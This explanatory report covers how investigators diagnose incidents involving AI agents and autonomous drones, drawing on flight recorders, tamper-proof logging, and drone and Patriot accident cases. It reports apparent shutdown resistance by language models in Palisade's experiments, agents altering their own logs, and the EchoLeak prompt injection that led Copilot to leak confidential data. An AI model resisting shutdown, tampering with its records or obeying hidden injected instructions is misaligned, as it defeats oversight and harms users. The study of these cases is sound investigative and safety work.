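For agents that act through software, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and matches each group to the information investigators can use to test for it.

System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors belong to a particular use and include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. An agent makes a cognitive error when it overlooks an input, misreads it, chooses badly, or carries out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that the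 agent has a human-like mind.

In their scheme, system prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation and change logs help to test system factors. The user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, and details of the tools help to test contextual factors. The model's reasoning text, its outputs and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that link the records are relevant to all three groups of factors. Random seeds, exact versions and access to the model are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

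Most of the five explanations fit easily into these groups. Poisoned data is a system factor. A badly worded order is a contextual factor, as is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A learned goal has no heading of its own. The agent's choice of the wrong goal would appear among the cognitive errors, but its cause would lie in training, where Ezell and colleagues list reinforcement of the wrong goal. An investigator who writes "the agent put the wrong goal first" therefore hasn't explained why the agent departed from its mission.

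Their case study was EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories explain what happened, but they don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or recognized the difference and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and the change logs to find out.

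Change logs matter because changes that look harmless individually can cause a failure together. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. For a drone, a list of every recent change to the detector, the scoring weights and the control code would let investigators test changes in combination as well as one at a time.

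Many companies don't keep logs for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. An armed force using a company's model on those terms would have to keep its own logs, or there might be none.

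Much of this scheme also applies to weapons, with control software in place of the scaffolding, and camera frames and satellite signals in place of web pages. But Ezell and colleagues wrote for agents whose developers can usually store a complete log on their own computers, while a drone that crashes far from its base may leave behind only what it transmitted and what survived the crash. They also acknowledge that they leave out causes specific to particular fields, which for a drone would include a cracked wing.

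### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early recorders logged navigation data, the pilots' use of the controls and the position of the control surfaces. Modern ones log more than 1,000 quantities, including the autopilot's settings. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent, which would continuously record sensor data and the machine's internal status.

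Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard for such a recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. It can store sensor readings, the robot's decisions with a reason for each, and, for every motor, both the position the software commanded and the position the motor reached. For a drone, comparing those positions would help to separate mechanical faults from software errors. If the software commanded a climb and the tail surface didn't move, the fault was mechanical. If it never commanded a climb, investigators should look at the software, its settings and its inputs.

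The draft also has a separate field for the robot's own time, in case its clock disagrees with the recorder's. (The draft's own example contains a puzzle of this kind. A summary record dated 20 April 2022 gives the latest entry in the recorder as 1 May. It is presumably a slip, but an investigator who found it in a real recorder would have to explain it.)

A military recorder would need stricter rules than these. Almost every field describing the robot's operation is optional, so a robot could comply while logging little more than the time. The robot's version number is optional too, and there is no field for a hash of its model. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The example recorder holds 400 entries, which at ten entries a second would cover only the last 40 seconds. If a drone turned off course ten minutes before it crashed, the record of the turn would be gone.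 Winfield regards the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022).

Investigators also need to treat the stored reason for each decision with caution. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for software that checks each action against written rules, because the log can include the rule that applied. A neural network's internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, which is worth saving but doesn't explain the decision by itself. The same paper leaves open what to record, how often and over what period.

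### Why the system's own log is not enough

A drone's log can be complete and still be wrong. If spoofing has led the drone out of its patrol area, the log will still show it inside. A radar track from the ground would show that the drone was steering by a false position, though it wouldn't prove spoofing, because a broken receiver could cause the same error. Video from bystanders, recordings by other radio receivers and the launch crew's notes are also useful because, like the radar track, they don't come from the drone's software.

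Someone may also have changed the log. An intruder who controls the drone's computer can delete the traces of the break-in, and an operator who made a mistake may have the password needed to hide it. The AI itself may have changed the log if it can write to the files, and language-model agents have already altered parts of their own records.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook that the crew write themselves. Readers have to trust the crew, even if they are honest and careful. A flight recorder is easier to trust because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes a protected chip that the operator didn't design as a substitute for the seal. The chip measures which software is running, its manufacturer vouches for the chip, and an independent party checks the result. This can show that the approved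 program wrote the log, but not that the program's sensors were right.

Write-once storage lets software add log entries but not change or delete them, so even an intruder with full control of the drone can't tamper with earlier ones. The drawback is that the storage can't reuse space, so engineers have to make it large enough for the longest mission.

On ordinary storage, a checksum offers less protection than it appears to. The ethical black box draft ends each record with one, using a "non-cryptographic" function. That catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. A chain of cryptographic hashes is harder to fake. For record number n, the recorder computes

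hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash for the previous record. If someone changes record 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the recorder also has to send the latest hash to a place which that person can't reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring an agent's audit trail on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold copies of. A military system would more likely use a separate computer at headquarters. The hash is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the mission.

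*Agent Flight Recorder* cites a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on forward integrity, which means that an intruder who breaks in at noon can't alter the morning's entries without leaving a trace. One way to achieve this is to authenticate each batch of entries with a secret key, then derive a new key from it and erase the old one. But the intruder can still write false entries from noon onwards, and no form of storage prevents that.

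### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, but the drone then selected the exact object to hit.

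Several pieces of evidence support their account. According to *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet Meduza's summary of the investigation, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the module from the attack wasn't encrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and examine code that revealed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

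The missing antennas rule out a pilot steering by radio, but not one steering through a fibre-optic cable. Kramer notes that pilots steer some drones this way, which requires no antenna and emits no radio signal. Meduza lists the grounds for calling the drones autonomous, and a search for a cable isn't among them. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The module's contents are stronger evidence than the missing antennas, because neither a remote pilot nor a drone flying to fixed coordinates would need code for recognising propane tanks. Together, the findings make a good case that the drone's software chose the aim point, not a pilot.

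That case depends on who handled the wreckage. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, which identifies the hardware but not the software on it. Meduza points out that the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the public has only the officials' word for what its module contained. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reported that Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident. Published hashes of the storage copies would at least let a later investigator check that nobody had changed the files since the Ukrainians copied them. The unexploded drones could also serve as sister systems if their model files have the same hashes as the file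 from the fatal drone, because tests on them would then apply to it too.

Public summaries are a poor substitute for this evidence. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident database, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the gas station and the drone hit a wall before reaching it, so an investigator who relied on the entry would wrongly attribute the choice of target to the drone.

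It is also unclear which object the drone selected. The experts said it was most likely propane tanks, and local air-defence officials said that Russia had also been aiming at pumps. The code shows what the drone could attack, but to establish what it selected that day, investigators would need the last camera frames and the detector's output for each one. If it selected a tank, the detector's scores would show how far that choice followed from settings that people had made.

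Nor has anyone publicly explained why the drone hit a building first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, while The Insider writes that it failed to manoeuvre around one. The operators may have set the approach too low, the terrain images may have been out of date, or a control surface may have jammed. The drone may also have locked on to an object and flown straight at it with no way to avoid obstacles. One expert told Kramer that the drone had been trained in virtual reality, so its simulator may have contained too few tall buildings. None of these explanations requires the drone to have had a goal other than the one it was given, since it was flying to the place its operators had chosen.

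A record of the commanded and actual control positions would narrow down the causes considerably. But a drone without antennas can't transmit this record before it explodes, so the record exists only if the software saved it to the module and that part of the storage survived.

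## Ruling out faults, automatic routines and operator error

Machines with no learned parts have been leaving their assigned routes since at least the 1950s, and the same causes can affect an AI system. It makes sense to check for these causes before asking what a network has learned, partly because the checks take less effort. They mostly involve comparing records.

### Building one timeline

The aircraft, its ground station and the radio link between them leave separate records. Investigators merge these into one table and convert every time to the same clock. A fixed correction is enough if a clock is always slow by the same amount, but many clocks also drift.

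To measure the drift, the team looks for events that both the drone and the ground station recorded, such as the arrival of a command. Suppose the drone's clock was three seconds slow at takeoff and five seconds slow when the last message arrived 100 minutes later. It was losing 0.02 seconds a minute, so ten minutes after the last message it would have been about 5.2 seconds slow. (A command relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit also takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, which matters when two events are close together.)

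Here is a short timeline for an imaginary drone that turned north and crossed a border:

| Corrected time | Ground station | Radio recordings | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Operator orders a left turn | Command goes out | Command arrives, drone turns left |
| 10:14:20 | Operator orders the drone to hold position | Strong noise on the channel | Link fails, nothing arrives |
| 10:14:50 | Screen shows "no link" | Noise continues | Lost-link routine starts |
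| 10:14:52 | No further commands | Noise continues | Software orders a turn to the north, control surfaces follow |

The team can now check for a mechanical fault, an automatic routine and an operator error, in that order. The control surfaces moved as the software commanded, so a mechanical fault didn't cause the turn. A programmed routine did start, 30 seconds after the link was lost, which should match the delay in the drone's settings. To find out whether the drone followed its instructions, the team compares its northward course with the "home" position in the mission file. If the file still contains an outdated base, the drone was following a setting that a person had entered.

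All three questions are worth asking even if the answer to the first is yes, because a drone with a broken compass may follow its instructions perfectly and still fly the wrong way. The noise in the example also needs explaining, since it could come from a faulty transmitter or an enemy jammer. If the northward course had matched neither the home position nor any other stored route, these questions would have left the turn unexplained, and a learned goal would be more plausible if the drone had a trained policy.

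### Two runaway aircraft

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a target drone, an F6F Hellcat propeller fighter converted to fly without a pilot, from Point Mugu in California. It soon went out of control. Air Force jets fired all their rockets at it but failed to bring it down, and it flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert. The incident, later nicknamed the Battle of Palmdale, scorched more than 1,000 acres.

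This drone had no trained component, and neither did the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter that flew towards Washington on 2 August 2010. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was supposed to follow a preprogrammed route near Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. The helicopter should then have returned to base, but it veered northwest and entered restricted airspace around the capital. The military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, and operators took about 30 minutes to regain control, according to IEEE Spectrum.

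A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said of the return routine, "That did not happen as planned." Despite its headline, The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributed the flight to a software error combined with "an unfortunate user action".

The accounts differ on what the software error did. IEEE Spectrum reports that it caused the loss of control, while the Navy's statement to FlightGlobal describes an anomaly that allowed the helicopter to deviate from its programmed procedure. These could be two different faults, and fixing one might not fix the other. A timeline would help distinguish them, because the first must occur before the link is lost and the second takes effect afterward.

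Operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, which shows that the helicopter could still receive and obey commands. This also gives investigators a reason to examine the first station, although switching may have worked only because it re-established the connection.

Even the distance needs checking. FlightGlobal gives it as 32 kilometres, or 20 nautical miles, while other outlets give 23 miles. Twenty nautical miles is 37 kilometres, or 23 ordinary miles, so the accounts agree apart from FlightGlobal's conversion to kilometres. An investigator who used the 32-kilometre figure would misplace the helicopter by five kilometres.

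If a trained policy had been running on the Fire Scout, someone would probably have suggested that it wanted to reach Washington. The case also shows that investigators can't rule out the lost-link routine as a cause just because a drone failed to fly home, since the routine may have started incorrectly or not at all.

### Finding a failed part

The MQ-9A Reaper is a large armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator fly by remote control. One came down in the Middle East on 31 August 2025, 19 hours into its mission. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ABBREVIATED ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2026) gives the cause as a chafed electrical wire inside the fuel control unit, which starved the engine of fuel. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart the engine and guided the drone without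 power for nearly ten minutes. US forces recovered the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest of the wreck on site.

White notes that this was the drone's first mission after mechanics had fitted a new engine. The board's president, however, found no evidence that their procedures had contributed, according to Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper*, a Polish account of the report. The Air Force requires a check flight after an engine change on most crewed aircraft, but not on the MQ-9. Such a flight might have revealed a problem earlier, but it is unknown whether the wire would have failed in a short test.

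The U.S. Air Force board reached its finding "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning it judged the cause more likely than not. Boards sometimes use a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence". A cause that is only 60% likely could meet the lower standard, so it helps to check which one applied when comparing findings.

Investigators can sometimes identify a broken part without recovering the wreckage. After another MQ-9A went into the sea, a U.S. Air Force board compared the speeds recorded by two electronic units. Both readings were accurate, but they differed, which could happen only if the propeller was no longer connected to the engine. The board concluded that a coupling had failed.

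While that drone was still in the air, the crew swapped workstations, either of which could fly the aircraft. The swap did not restore thrust, and the drone hit the water 23 minutes after the first warning. Task & Purpose explains that a swap like this can get round a fault in the pilot's own equipment, so its failure made the console a much less likely cause.

A misleading sensor reading can make an aircraft appear to disobey. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a crash in which an MQ-1 Predator, an older and smaller drone, lost its engine coolant, leaving a temperature sensor exposed to the outside air. The aircraft's computer wrongly treated the low reading as a cold engine starting up. Following its rules for a cold start, it overrode the pilot's commands and sent the engine more fuel. The crew had to bring the drone down at sea.

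A trained policy that received the same false reading could override its operator for the same reason. Investigators therefore have to check sensor readings against each other and against what is physically possible. An engine that has been running for hours doesn't turn cold in a few seconds, so a sudden drop in its temperature reading suggests a problem with the sensor or its surroundings.

Some inquiries can't get this far. In 2017 an MQ-1B lost its link while flying normally at 13,000 feet, and searchers never found it. The U.S. Air Force board ruled out the weather, the cockpit equipment and its maintenance. It gave the cause as the loss of the link followed by the failure to restore it, which doesn't explain why the link failed. Radar operators and a fighter crew couldn't be certain they had seen the drone where it lost contact or near its emergency route, so it is also unclear whether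 the lost-link routine ever ran. If such a drone had carried a trained policy, investigators would have learned almost nothing about its goals by ruling out the weather and the cockpit.

### The crash of an AI combat aircraft

No official accident report appears to be public for a combat aircraft that crashed while an AI pilot was in control. The nearest case involves the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after takeoff in California on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued that day, called it "premature to speculate" about the circumstances.

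OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, classed the crash as a malfunction of the aircraft's AI system before a cause had been announced. In May, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

The jet's autopilot handles the basics of flying, while separate mission software, often called the AI pilot, chooses manoeuvres based on a person's directions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the fault was in the autopilot. An autopilot with the wrong figures for the aircraft's weight or balance can move the controls too far or not far enough, whatever manoeuvre the AI pilot has chosen. The word "AI" in the database entry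 therefore wrongly suggests that the mission software was at fault.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft. The public explanation doesn't reveal whether the autopilot miscalculated or someone had given it wrong data, although the decision to change the software suggests a miscalculation. General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together, but they have published much less than a typical MQ-9 accident report contains. Their finding is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against flight data.

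### When an automatic routine takes over

A lost-link routine usually consists of a stored route and rules for when to start flying it. To test whether the routine caused a departure, investigators compare the flight path with the copy of the route on the aircraft, not only the copy at the ground station. In one accident, an MQ-9A crew updated the starting point of the emergency route and tried to send it to the aircraft. The ground station later lost the drone's signal during final approach because another MQ-9A on the ground was transmitting at high power, according to the U.S. Air Force. In such a case, investigators need to know whether the new starting point reached the drone. They also need the radio log of the other MQ-9A, even though it was not part of the mission.

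Automatic routines can take over at awkward moments. In August 2023, an MQ-9A lost the signal from its ground station just as it touched down. It then carried out a go-around, breaking off the landing to climb away and try again. To someone beside the runway, this might have looked like a refusal to land, but the U.S. Air Force board found that it was a programmed response to losing the link at high speed. The board attributed the accident to the loss of the signal and the crew's failure to respond correctly while the routine was running.

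The reverse mistake is to believe that a routine is flying the aircraft when it isn't. An MQ-1B Predator crashed in March 2016 after its crew lost contact and switched to another control station. The new station reconnected, but the crew stopped receiving data from the drone about five seconds later. They concluded that the link had failed in both directions and that the drone was flying its emergency route.

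In fact, the drone was still receiving their commands. The throttle at the new station was set to idle, and an automatic mode was holding the airspeed steady. With so little power, the drone could maintain its speed only by descending, and it flew into the ground. The U.S. Air Force board described it as "commanded in the blind". Air Force Times (2017) adds that an instructor pilot was present unexpectedly and distracted the crew.

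An inquiry that relied on the crew's honest testimony would have concluded that the drone was flying itself. Operators of any system with an AI pilot may make the same mistake, sincerely reporting that the AI was in control while their own station was still sending commands. Investigators should look for those commands in the station's outgoing log and then check whether they reached the aircraft. They can also use the flight path, since a steady descent at constant airspeed fits an idle throttle much better than an emergency route that should have kept the drone in the air.

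### Wrong inputs and mistaken modes

Human causes take several forms that require different repairs. A person may enter the wrong command, or enter a command meant for one mode while the system is in another, which engineers call mode confusion. A person may also make a specification error when writing an order, so that the system correctly carries out a flawed order.

A command in the log doesn't prove that a person meant to send it. During a deployment of Fire Scouts aboard the USS Halyburton, operators found that the space bar on their keyboards sometimes acted like the enter key, according to UAS Vision. If the log stored only the resulting command, it would look deliberate. With a log of individual key presses, investigators could see that the operator had pressed the space bar and that the console was at fault.

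A US Navy accident in June 2025 raises the same problem. A support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy didn't respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, so the phrase could mean either an operator's mistake or a software fault.

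The following month, two drone boats collided in another Navy test. One had stalled, and officials were trying to fix a software problem when the other ran into it. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes the second boat riding over the first one's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. A single unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment.

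If the source is right, an investigator would need to compare the message one company's software sent with the message the other's received. Suppose the autonomy software sends "stop", but the boat's software doesn't recognise the command and keeps the last speed it was given. The boat would hit something even though each company could show that its program ran as written.

A third naval case is harder to assess because the public account is second-hand. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that retells a Wall Street Journal story, describes a May 2025 exercise in which the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats. None of the commands took effect, the engines dropped to idle, and crews spent the night towing the vessels ashore. Engineers might reasonably program a boat to idle when it receives a message it can't interpret, so rejecting the commands need not have been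 defiance. Investigators should be able to tell from the boats' error codes which inputs the boats rejected and why.

Mode confusion has caused several Reaper crashes. In February 2024, an MQ-9A in Africa took off under automatic control. The checklist required the pilot to move the throttle to 100% after starting the automatic takeoff, but the pilot didn't. The mistake had no effect until the pilot took manual control and the throttle setting began to control thrust. According to The Torch, thrust then fell and the pilot increased it too late.

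The board used a simulator to test how much the pilot's response mattered. The simulation indicated that moving the throttle within 18 seconds of the change to manual control would probably have prevented the crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. This supports treating the late response as a cause. The design also has a weakness, because the throttle could be in the wrong position for so long without any effect, and another pilot could make the same mistake.

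In an earlier crash in Nevada, someone had set up the throttle incorrectly, so it commanded reverse thrust when the pilot switched off the autopilot's altitude hold with the throttle not fully forward. The U.S. Air Force report found that the pilot didn't recognise this. The pilot headed back to base with what seemed to be an engine problem and let the drone slow until it stalled. The engine was doing what the throttle commanded, so examining the engine alone would not have revealed the cause.

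Boards don't always classify such mistakes in the same way. In another MQ-9A accident, the pilot shut down the engine, but earlier malfunctions made it appear from the cockpit display that the engine was still running. The crew relied on the display, tried to go around and crashed. Air Combat Command reported the cause as pilot error. The board for the 2016 Predator crash, however, counted the lack of any clear indication that the aircraft was still receiving commands as part of the cause. An investigator should record the false or missing indication separately from the judgement about blame, because the next crew will face the same display.

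### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Patriot system at the time classified aircraft and missiles by written criteria, not learned ones.

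In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria for this class covered the many such missiles in use worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent the Tornado an electronic request to identify itself as friendly but got no reply, and the board concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed.

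The crew believed the missile was heading towards them and had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not covered false alarms enough. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to get a wider picture of the air traffic.

In a January 2005 report on the Patriot's performance in the war, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to assess each target. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

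These numbers make even a rare error dangerous. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose a system makes one million such observations and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 100,000. It will produce ten false missiles, more than the nine real ones. An operator who has learned to trust every alert would then be wrong more often than right. (The error rate here is only for illustration. The actual rate isn't public.)

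An investigator can test the classification by running the Tornado's recorded speed, height and direction through the criteria. If the aircraft meets the criteria for an anti-radiation missile every time, the software worked as designed, and the fault lies partly in the criteria. One way to test the crew's role is to give other crews the same information and the same minute to decide. If most of them also fire, replacing the original crew won't prevent another accident.

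### Testing an ambiguous order

Overly broad criteria are one kind of specification error, and instructions in words are especially prone to such errors. Suppose an officer tells a drone run by a language-model agent to search a valley and to return when its battery reaches 20%. The battery reaches 20% with a quarter of the valley still unsearched, and the drone keeps searching. It may have ignored the order to return, or it may have treated finishing the search as more important because nobody had told it which order took priority.

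The test is to clarify the order, change nothing else and run the mission again. The officer would add that the drone must return at 20% battery even if the search is unfinished. If it then turns back every time, the ambiguity was at least part of the cause. If it still carries on, the wording isn't a sufficient explanation. The longer order may also draw more attention to the battery, so a careful team would run a third version that repeats the original order with the same emphasis as the clarified one but leaves the priority unsettled.

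Researchers have applied this test to apparent self-preservation in language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems, warned them that their computer might shut down before they had finished, and asked them to allow it. Palisade first reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown anyway in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Many people took this as evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

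Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to finish their maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The interference disappeared in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers also removed the conflict by asking models to shut themselves down partway through a task, and all of them complied. A model that valued its own survival would have had a reason to resist then too.

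Palisade replied with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. How clear and emphatic the instruction was made a difference, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation. But models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which developers generally train them to treat as more authoritative. Ambiguity about priorities doesn't easily explain that result.

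The number of runs also limits what such a test can establish. If a model interferes in 7% of runs, the probability of seeing no interference in 20 runs is 0.93²⁰, or about 23%, even if the new wording has no effect. With 100 runs, it falls below 0.1%. If a model interferes in only 1% of runs, the probability of seeing no interference in 100 runs is still about 37%, and a team would need about 300 runs to bring it below 5%.

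A clean result also does not prove that the model has no learned goal. Training may have given it a strong tendency to finish its task, which affects its behaviour whenever the instructions leave room. The clearer order would then suppress the behaviour without removing the tendency. This is still a different diagnosis from self-preservation. It predicts that the model will accept a shutdown once the work is done, whereas self-preservation predicts that it will still resist.

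An investigator can use this test on a weapon only if its behaviour depends on an instruction that people can change. For a scripted autopilot, the clarification might be an extra line in the mission file, such as a rule for when two limits conflict. A policy that learned entirely from rewards may not accept instructions. Its designers could correct the reward and retrain it, but that would produce a different policy, whose good behaviour wouldn't prove why the original left its mission.

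## Testing for jamming, spoofing and a hijacked link

Even if a drone's hardware works and its mission file is correct, an adversary can make it leave its task by interfering with its signals or sensors. Each form of interference leaves traces, but non-hostile causes can leave similar ones.

| Interference | What the attacker changes | Trace | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The noise on a satellite or control channel | Received power rises while every signal on the channel fades | A friendly transmitter nearby, or faulty electronics on board |
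| Satellite spoofing | The position, speed or time that the receiver computes | The satellite position disagrees with the motion sensors | Reflected signals, or a drifting motion sensor |
| False commands | The orders that reach the aircraft | The aircraft logs a command that its ground station did not send | A second authorised station, or a gap in the ground log |
| Visual deception | The scene in front of the camera | The detector gives a wrong label to a decoy or a patterned object | Glare, snow, or a harmless object that resembles a target |

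### Jamming

Signals from navigation satellites are so weak on arrival that ordinary electronics can jam them by accident. Andrew Dempster of the University of New South Wales told a 2011 conference that television towers, laptops and MP3 players could overpower GPS signals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*.

Jamming makes every satellite signal fade at once, but so does a broken antenna cable. Jamming raises the total power at the receiver, while a broken cable normally lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Investigators can tell the two apart if the drone logged its receiver's noise level as well as its position. They also need records from other receivers, because a powerful jammer should affect every aircraft in the area, whereas a faulty transmitter on one drone may affect only that drone.

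Those receivers have to be high enough to pick up the interference that would reach a drone. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, from the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, explains that terrain, vegetation and buildings quickly weaken interference near the ground. So a truck's receiver that worked all night is poor evidence that a drone 300 metres above it had a signal.

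A drone that loses satellite navigation may hold its compass heading. If a wind of 5 m/s blows across its path and nothing on board measures the drift, the drone will be 18 km off course after an hour, although nobody steered it there. Investigators can check whether the direction of the error matches the wind at the time.

### How spoofing moves a drone

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes spoofing a small drone's GPS receiver at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone can take over a drone this way.

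Their transmitter tracked the real satellites and broadcast copies of the signals, aligned with the originals to within metres at the drone's antenna. Once the copies were stronger than the real signals, the receiver followed them, and the operator could shift them to make the receiver calculate a false position or speed.

The drone was hovering on autopilot at about 60 feet, 620 metres from the transmitter, with a safety pilot ready to keep it under control. When the false signals made it appear to be rising, the autopilot flew it down to compensate. The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the satellite height, but its software still used the vertical speed calculated from satellite signals, which was enough for the attack to work. An investigator who ruled out spoofing because the drone had an altimeter would have been wrong.

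Steering the drone precisely was much harder than making it crash, because the operator had to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot would respond.

A careful spoofer leaves few traces in the signal. Real satellite signals arrive from different directions and normally differ in strength, while copies from a single transmitter can be unnaturally uniform. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) uses this uniformity as a warning sign. It also describes attackers who rebroadcast real signals with a delay, which can shift the computed position without the receiver detecting an anomaly. Another trace is the distortion that appears when real and false signals overlap. But Shepard and colleagues point out that reflections from the surroundings cause similar distortion, and that the two are hard to tell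 apart when the receiver is moving.

### The consistency check

The drone's navigation filter often provides better evidence. This software combines satellite positions with readings from motion sensors. Between satellite updates, it predicts where the drone should be from its last position and its measured movement. The standard check scores the gap between the prediction and the next satellite position:

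score = (east gap / expected error)² + (north gap / expected error)²

The expected error is the standard deviation of the gap in normal flight. (This version assumes that the east and north errors are unrelated. The general version, in *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* (2020), uses a matrix that allows for a connection between them.)

Suppose the satellite position is 60 m east and 80 m north of the prediction, and the expected error is 25 m in each direction. The score is 2.4² + 3.2², or 16. With only ordinary noise, the scores follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99.9% of them are below 13.8, so a score of 16 is suspicious.

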